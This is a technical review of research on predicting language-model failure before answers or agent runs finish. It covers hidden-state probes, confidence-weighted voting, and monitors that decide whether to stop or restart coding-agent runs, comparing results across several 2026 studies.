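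For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether answers would be correct 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these baselines. Among obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse. Both differences are within the variation between test splits. The probe beat the baselines by more when distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B.

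Kazei's explanation is that refusing is the model's own behavior, while correctness depends on whether its answer matches the facts. The hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the first token, and Qwen's refusals nearly always start with a phrase about its knowledge cut-off, so that state must already encode whether the reply will open this way. On questions Qwen had answered wrongly, pushing the hidden state in the refusal direction could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about 30% ended as one. The probe seems to detect the opening phrase more than a lack of knowledge. Predicting a refusal also saves little computation, because the refusal is visible within a few tokens.

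Llama 3.2 3B is an exception on correctness. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the probe is than the best text baseline on balanced samples of two existing sets of factual questions.

| Questions | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 4.4 | 24.9 | 20.8 |
| TriviaQA | 9.6 | 21.3 | 17.7 |

Size doesn't explain the gap, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the gap comes from a training stage in which Llama 3 learned to refuse questions it would otherwise answer wrongly with confidence, but did not test this. The result shows that a prompt-only probe can detect much more than the visible difficulty of a question. But Kazei used greedy decoding with one answer per question, so the probe detects which questions this model gets wrong, not which attempts fail.

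### Difficulty is useful for routing

For some decisions, a score that only detects hard questions is enough. Bulut names routing before generation as a sound use of difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router from prompt-only probes, and it saved money on both MATH and GSM8K. All their models did well on GSM8K, so the router chose a cheap one. It reached 94.5% accuracy at a cost of $0.34, compared with 94.4% and $2.40 for gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort.

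The hardest questions are not always the best ones to spend more on. Suppose an operator can check answers and allows a second attempt whenever the first one fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the second attempt adds

p(1 − p)

to the chance of success. That is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but less than 0.05 when p is either 0.05 or 0.95.

Gains from routing to a stronger model follow a similar pattern. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) grouped 200 questions by how many models failed on them. Compared with the average of two small models, GPT-5.4 scored 46 points higher on the second-hardest group, 33 higher on the hardest, 31 higher on the second-easiest, and 6 lower on the easiest.

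They then measured uncertainty by how often a small model changed its answer across seven rewordings of the question, and sent questions of intermediate uncertainty to a stronger model. In three of four tests, this improved on the best alternative, usually random routing, by less than one percentage point. In the fourth, it improved by 4.4 points. The rewordings also require extra generation, so the method would rarely have been worth using here.

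Difficulty can also mislead an operator judging a single answer. Bao and colleagues correlated a model's signals on mathematics problems it had solved with the share of other models that failed them. The correlation was 0.54 for solution length and 0.49 for disagreement across rewordings, but only 0.14 for token entropy. A long solution or an unstable answer may therefore indicate a hard problem that the model has solved correctly.

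### How strong the signal within a question is

Evidence that confidence can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question is clearer once the answers are complete. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 attempts per question from nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. They compared four confidence scores by calibration, by how often a correct attempt scored higher than an incorrect one at the same question, and by how well the scores worked as weights in a majority vote. The last column gives the share of attempts saved by using a weighted vote of ten instead of an unweighted vote with the same accuracy.

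| Score | Calibration error (ECE) | Pairs ranked correctly | Attempts saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" when asked if the answer is right | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting, while the within-question measure correctly ranked the four scores by how useful they were for voting. With only four scores, a random ordering would match one time in 24. But the result makes sense, because a vote compares only attempts at the same question.

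In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that none of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the remaining cases, so weighting corrected fewer than 1% of answers. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because the best score of Taubenfeld and colleagues improved accuracy by only 1.1% with ten attempts, and a separate test of each combination could easily miss a gain that small. Althoubi also found that a higher answer probability could predict a correct answer with reasoning switched off, but a wrong answer in the same model with reasoning switched on.

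The evidence is weaker early in the trace. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from the hidden state at the first reasoning step, 98% of the full trace's AUROC. As Bulut points out, the paper's within-question analysis covers only full traces, and one of its effects is only 0.13 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54. Ren and colleagues' token confidence was a similarly weak predictor within questions after 4,096 tokens.

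Better training targets might help. Subhnil and colleagues compared two probes on the same hidden states of Qwen3-8B. The probe trained on final answers wrongly scored traces that had collapsed partway above traces that were still recoverable in 76% of pairs. The probe trained partly on the success rates of continuations made this error in only 40% of pairs. The probes also differed in design, so the training target may not fully explain the gap.

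### Controls for a claim of early prediction

Different claims about an early predictor require different comparisons.

| Claim | What a test has to show |
|---|---|
| The score recognises hard questions | It ranks questions from outside the training set better than chance |
| Hidden states add to the visible text | The probe beats a classifier that has the question's wording, length, topic and known difficulty, and any text generated so far |
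| The score is specific to this model | It beats difficulty estimates from people or other models |
| The reasoning adds to the prompt | It beats a probe on the last prompt token, trained on the same questions |
| The score detects failing attempts | It ranks several sampled attempts at the same question, using answer-free prefixes and a token limit that cuts off few traces |
| The score is worth acting on | With equal computation, it leads to better decisions than a fixed token limit, random choice or a fresh attempt |

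A test of the fifth claim needs many questions that have both correct and incorrect attempts, not just many attempts. Attempts at the same question resemble each other, so confidence intervals should be calculated by resampling whole questions. The interval was about 0.03 either side of the estimate for Bulut's 22 problems and about 0.10 for Kirin's 43 questions. Results should also be reported for each question, because an average can hide a few questions on which failures are rare but easy to spot.

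It also helps to decide in advance how large a gain would matter. Subhnil and colleagues required a lead of 0.05 in AUROC over the best baseline that didn't use hidden states. Their correctness probe beat a classifier using text features, but by less than that.

These controls can require little compute. Bulut's second and third analyses needed no new generation because other researchers had published all their sampled attempts, including the failures.

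## Predicting failure early in long agent runs

An agent gives its answer after many actions. A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report, searches the repository, opens files, runs tests and edits code, often over dozens of steps. Hidden tests then check whether its final patch works. The prefix therefore contains tool results as well as the model's own text. Tool results could make prediction easier because some of them, such as test results, are evidence from outside the model. Good predictions are also more useful here, because runs are long and each step may process the whole history again. But abandoning a run discards everything the agent has learned about the repository.

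### Attempts at the same coding task

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs from two public collections, covering four combinations of model and agent software. The largest group has 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B on 6,306 tasks. They tried to predict success at seven checkpoints between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens, counting tool output, and tested each predictor on repositories it had not trained on. The predictors included:

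- a logistic regression on eight features of the bug report and up to 18 counts of what the agent had done, such as files opened, errors and repeated commands
- a regression trained only on differences between successful and failed attempts at the same task
- a classifier based on embeddings of the bug report, the agent's first message and the first tool result
- Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that they fine-tuned on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task.

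None of the predictors could separate the attempts at a task that would fail from those that would succeed. At 20,000 tokens, within-task AUROC (calculated like within-question AUROC, but with tasks instead of questions) was 0.50, or chance, for both the regression trained on same-task differences and the language model. The embeddings, tested at 5,000 tokens, reached 0.49. On the largest group, the first regression improved to 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23% of runs were still going at 60,000.

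By 20,000 tokens, 87.5% of the runs in that group had run tests, but only 32.8% had edited any code, so at least 54.7% had run tests without changing anything. Those tests could only show how the original code behaves, which is the same for every attempt. This may be why they helped so little.

The regressions give stronger evidence than the language model. The language model's probability estimates were worse than a constant guess of 0.5 on every test split, which suggests overfitting. Its input was also limited to 4,096 tokens. A better-trained monitor might find some signal, though even at the end of a run, the overlap between the agent's edits and the reference solution separated successes from failures with a within-task AUROC of only 0.62.

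### When restarting pays

Suppose an operator allows B tokens for a task and the agent has used b of them. Restarting raises the chance of success only if

P(a fresh attempt succeeds within B − b tokens) > P(the current attempt succeeds within B tokens in total)

If a run capped at 75,000 tokens is stopped at 20,000, a fresh attempt has 55,000 left. If the new attempt needs 50,000 tokens to solve the task, it succeeds, and the two attempts use 70,000 in total. If it needs 60,000, it runs out, although it would have fit within the original cap.

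Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs. At 20,000 tokens, their learned rule scored the active runs using the regression on the bug report and the agent's actions, then stopped the lowest-scoring half. A random rule stopped the same share. Another recorded attempt at the same task replaced each stopped run. The table shows the share of runs that solved the task under the 75,000-token cap.

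| Agent software and model | Continue | Learned restart | Random restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The learned rule beat the random one by up to 1.98 percentage points, even though its scores barely distinguished attempts at the same task. An invented example shows how this can happen. On an easy task, continuing succeeds 80% of the time and restarting 50%. On a hard task, the figures are 10% and 5%. If the learned rule stops every attempt at the hard task and none at the easy one, the average success rate across the two tasks is 42.5%. If the random rule stops half of the attempts at each, the average is 36.25%. The learned rule does better only because it restarts attempts at the hard task, where restarting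 lowers the success rate less. Both rules do worse than continuing every attempt, which succeeds 45% of the time.

Srinivasan and colleagues calculate this between-task part of the difference as

Σ (nₜ/N) × D̄ₜ × v̄ₜ

where nₜ/N is the share of all starting attempts that belong to task t and are still active at the checkpoint, D̄ₜ is how much more often the learned rule stops them than the random rule does, and v̄ₜ is the average change in success from restarting. In the example, it equals ½ × 0.5 × (−5) + ½ × (−0.5) × (−30), or 6.25 points, the whole difference between the two rules. In the SWE-agent runs, 1.75 of the 1.98 points came from the choice of tasks and only about 0.24 from the choice of attempts.

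Restarting also used more tokens than continuing, because the new attempt had to explore the repository again. With SWE-agent, runs averaged 69,900 tokens under the learned rule and 68,100 when continued. Continuing had a higher success rate and used fewer tokens in all 56 restart set-ups at the 75,000-token cap, and in 216 of 224 across caps from 30,000 to 100,000. Seven of the other eight were exact ties.

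### Restarting with better information

Restarts can help if an operator knows how likely the current attempt is to succeed. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this chance for 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They rebuilt the state of the repository at intermediate steps and resumed the agent many times from each one. In 30 of the runs, they found a point where the chance of success looked at least ten percentage points higher with a fresh start than with continuing. This point came at step 7 on average, which left most of the 100-step budget for a new attempt. When they restarted the agent from scratch with the remaining steps, 39% of attempts succeeded, compared with 26% when it continued.

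An operator could not do this in practice, because the measurements took about 331 continuations per run and Shen and colleagues already knew that the runs had failed. Opportunities were also limited, since only 21 of the 150 tasks had two to six successes in eight attempts.

Asking a stronger model to find the mistake did not work as a substitute. Four OpenAI models read the transcripts and marked the first error. At about two thirds of the marked steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the chance of success had not dropped. Restarting at the marked steps would have lowered the overall success rate by 3 to 8 points, partly because the two newest models also marked errors in eight of ten successful runs.

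The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit, usually at a step where the agent was only reading. A wrong idea about the cause of a bug can determine the outcome before it produces any visible error, which would help explain why early monitors perform so badly.

### Stopping without a replacement

An operator can also abandon a run without replacing it. This saves tokens but can only reduce the number of solved tasks, so Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, look at the cost per solved task. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. Relative to running everything to the end, the cost per solved task is

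(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Stopping therefore pays if g > m + r.

Their monitor averages the scores of five fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, each of which processes the agent's last three steps. They tested it on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python repositories. The monitor added 1.5% to costs and stopped 1.0% of successful runs, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. These figures imply that g was about 7%. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 cost of the runs themselves.

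A monitor can lower the cost per solved task while greatly reducing the number of tasks solved. With the same threshold on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the small monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24.2%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104.

The monitor's AUROC was about 0.64 after five steps on both sets. The agent attempted each task once, so this figure compares runs on different tasks. A monitor that only recognises hard tasks can evidently be worth using if the operator is willing to leave those tasks unsolved. But Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a filter that rejects them before the run starts would also save the first 20,000 tokens.

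### How the signal grows

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found more signal later in runs, but mainly for weaker models. One of their collections is the same set of 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs that Srinivasan and colleagues used, so the two studies' results on it are not independent. Within-task AUROC on those runs stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two to twenty turns. The results differed in another collection, which has 80,036 runs by three older Llama 3 models.

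| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

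In a third collection, covering 17 models, failures were harder to predict for more capable models. Within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, so good results with small or old models may not carry over to current ones.

Hidden states did not help much either. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on two open models at four points within the first ten turns, and average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one and 0.513 for the other. The second test was large enough to detect an AUROC of about 0.55, so it rules out a strong signal but could have missed a slight one. The same hidden states contained plenty of other information, and could be used to identify almost perfectly which repository the agent was working on.

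*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much higher figures for probes. After one round of TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, AUROC was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early results may reflect how hard each task is. The models are also small, which may make their failures easier to recognise.

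### Progress measured as a share of the run

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors work after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a run. The table shows AUROC for a classifier that uses all the paper's structural features, such as the number of steps and how steps depend on earlier ones, and for one that uses only the size of the run so far. SWE-Gym contains coding tasks, and tau-bench contains customer-service tasks.

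| Runs and features | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, all features | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| SWE-Gym, size only | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| tau-bench, all features | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.643 | 0.665 |
| tau-bench, size only | 0.621 | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.629 |

On SWE-Gym, failure seems as easy to detect after a quarter of the run as at the end, largely because checkpoints set as a share of the run reveal its final length. Failed runs tended to be shorter, and size alone predicted failure almost as well as all the features together. Each of the 376 runs was also on a different task, so the results don't show how well failure can be predicted among attempts at the same task.

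Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the 25% result as a real-time alarm. Finding the 25% point requires knowing the run's final length, which can leak information about whether the run failed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak for Automata, a published failure monitor. Its AUROC was 0.63 after 25% of the run but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of text. Predicting failure from final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

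### How accurate a monitor has to be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also asked how well a monitor would have to predict failure for stopping runs early to increase the number of tasks solved. In their simulation, an operator has a fixed number of tokens for 250 coding tasks and wants to solve as many as possible. Stopping a run frees tokens for another attempt at any unsolved task. The operator already chooses tasks by estimated chance of success per token, based partly on another model's results. The simulation then adds artificial monitors, each with a chosen within-task AUROC, that stop runs after five turns.

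To increase the number of solved tasks, the artificial monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 this early. If the artificial monitor made more of its errors on hard tasks, it needed 0.90 to 1.00. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did help with 25 million.

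The threshold is probably so high because the operator already favours tasks the agent is likely to solve. Most runs in progress are therefore worth finishing, and each false alarm may stop a run that would have succeeded. The thresholds would differ for other tasks, budgets and ways of choosing tasks.

Choosing which tasks to attempt made a much larger difference. In a simulation with 500 tasks and 2 million tokens, an operator solved 53 tasks by taking them in order, 162 by choosing them based on another model's results, and 173 by choosing them based on the agent's true success rates. The simulation also supplied each task's average token use, which an operator would not normally know in advance.

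### Waiting longer and keeping the edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its monitor, FailFast, is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that takes the bug report and the agent's last eight steps and latest edit as input. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. After that, it scores every step and stops the run once enough scores point to failure.

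FailFast is trained on progress during a run as well as the final outcome. Wang and colleagues replayed each training run and, after each edit, counted how many of the tests that the finished patch must pass were already passing. They trained the monitor to predict this progress and to rank successful attempts above failed ones at the same task and a similar stage.

They set the alarm to stop about 5% of successful runs and measured what share of all tokens this saved on SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, they tested a rule that uses only the number of steps.

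| Agent model | FailFast | Step count only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.0% |

The step count alone provides more than half of the saving. FailFast's errors also reduce the number of solved tasks. With Qwen3.6-27B, its alarms would lower the number of successes in 500 test runs from 333 to about 317. By the formula from Liang and colleagues, the number of tokens used per solved task still falls by about 16%.

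The second part of the method, RestartSmart, gives the stopped agent another attempt. The new attempt starts without the old conversation, but the agent can inspect the old run's code edits and apply or ignore them, so the method partly continues the old run. To avoid saving a half-finished change, the system lets the old run continue to its next edit and then waits until five steps pass without another.

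For this test, Wang and colleagues used a looser alarm that stopped about a quarter of successful runs. The next table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of tasks without intervention. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Result | Restart from scratch | Restart with saved edits |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped by mistake that then failed | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
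| Failing runs that the restart rescued | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| Final success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Saved edits led to 25 more successes than restarting from scratch. Fifteen of these came from runs that the monitor should not have stopped and ten from failing runs, so the edits helped more by limiting the damage from false alarms than by rescuing failing runs.

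Restarting from scratch gained only 0.2 points and used 18.2% more tokens, so Wang and colleagues agree with Srinivasan and colleagues on this question. Their positive results come from a different setup.

| | Srinivasan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One check, at 20,000 tokens | Every step after the first 20 |
| Training signal | Final outcomes, with same-task pairs for some predictors | Final outcomes, same-task pairs and test progress |
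| Recovery | A fresh start with the tokens left under the cap | Optional saved edits and a full new budget |

The 71.8% under the new budget is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues compare it with a single ordinary attempt that used far fewer tokens. They did not test whether the operator would have achieved more by letting every run finish and using the extra 43.8% in tokens for second attempts at some tasks.

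It is also unclear how well FailFast recognises a failing attempt rather than a hard task. Each training pair comes from a single task, but the reported detection rates combine different tasks. With an alarm that stopped about 15% of successful runs, FailFast caught 58.1% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures, and it still caught 44.9% when Wang and colleagues removed the agent's recent steps from its input. Srinivasan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model in an adaptation of FailFast, but they left out the test-progress training and checked each run only once. Neither study measured the full monitor's within-task AUROC after step 20.
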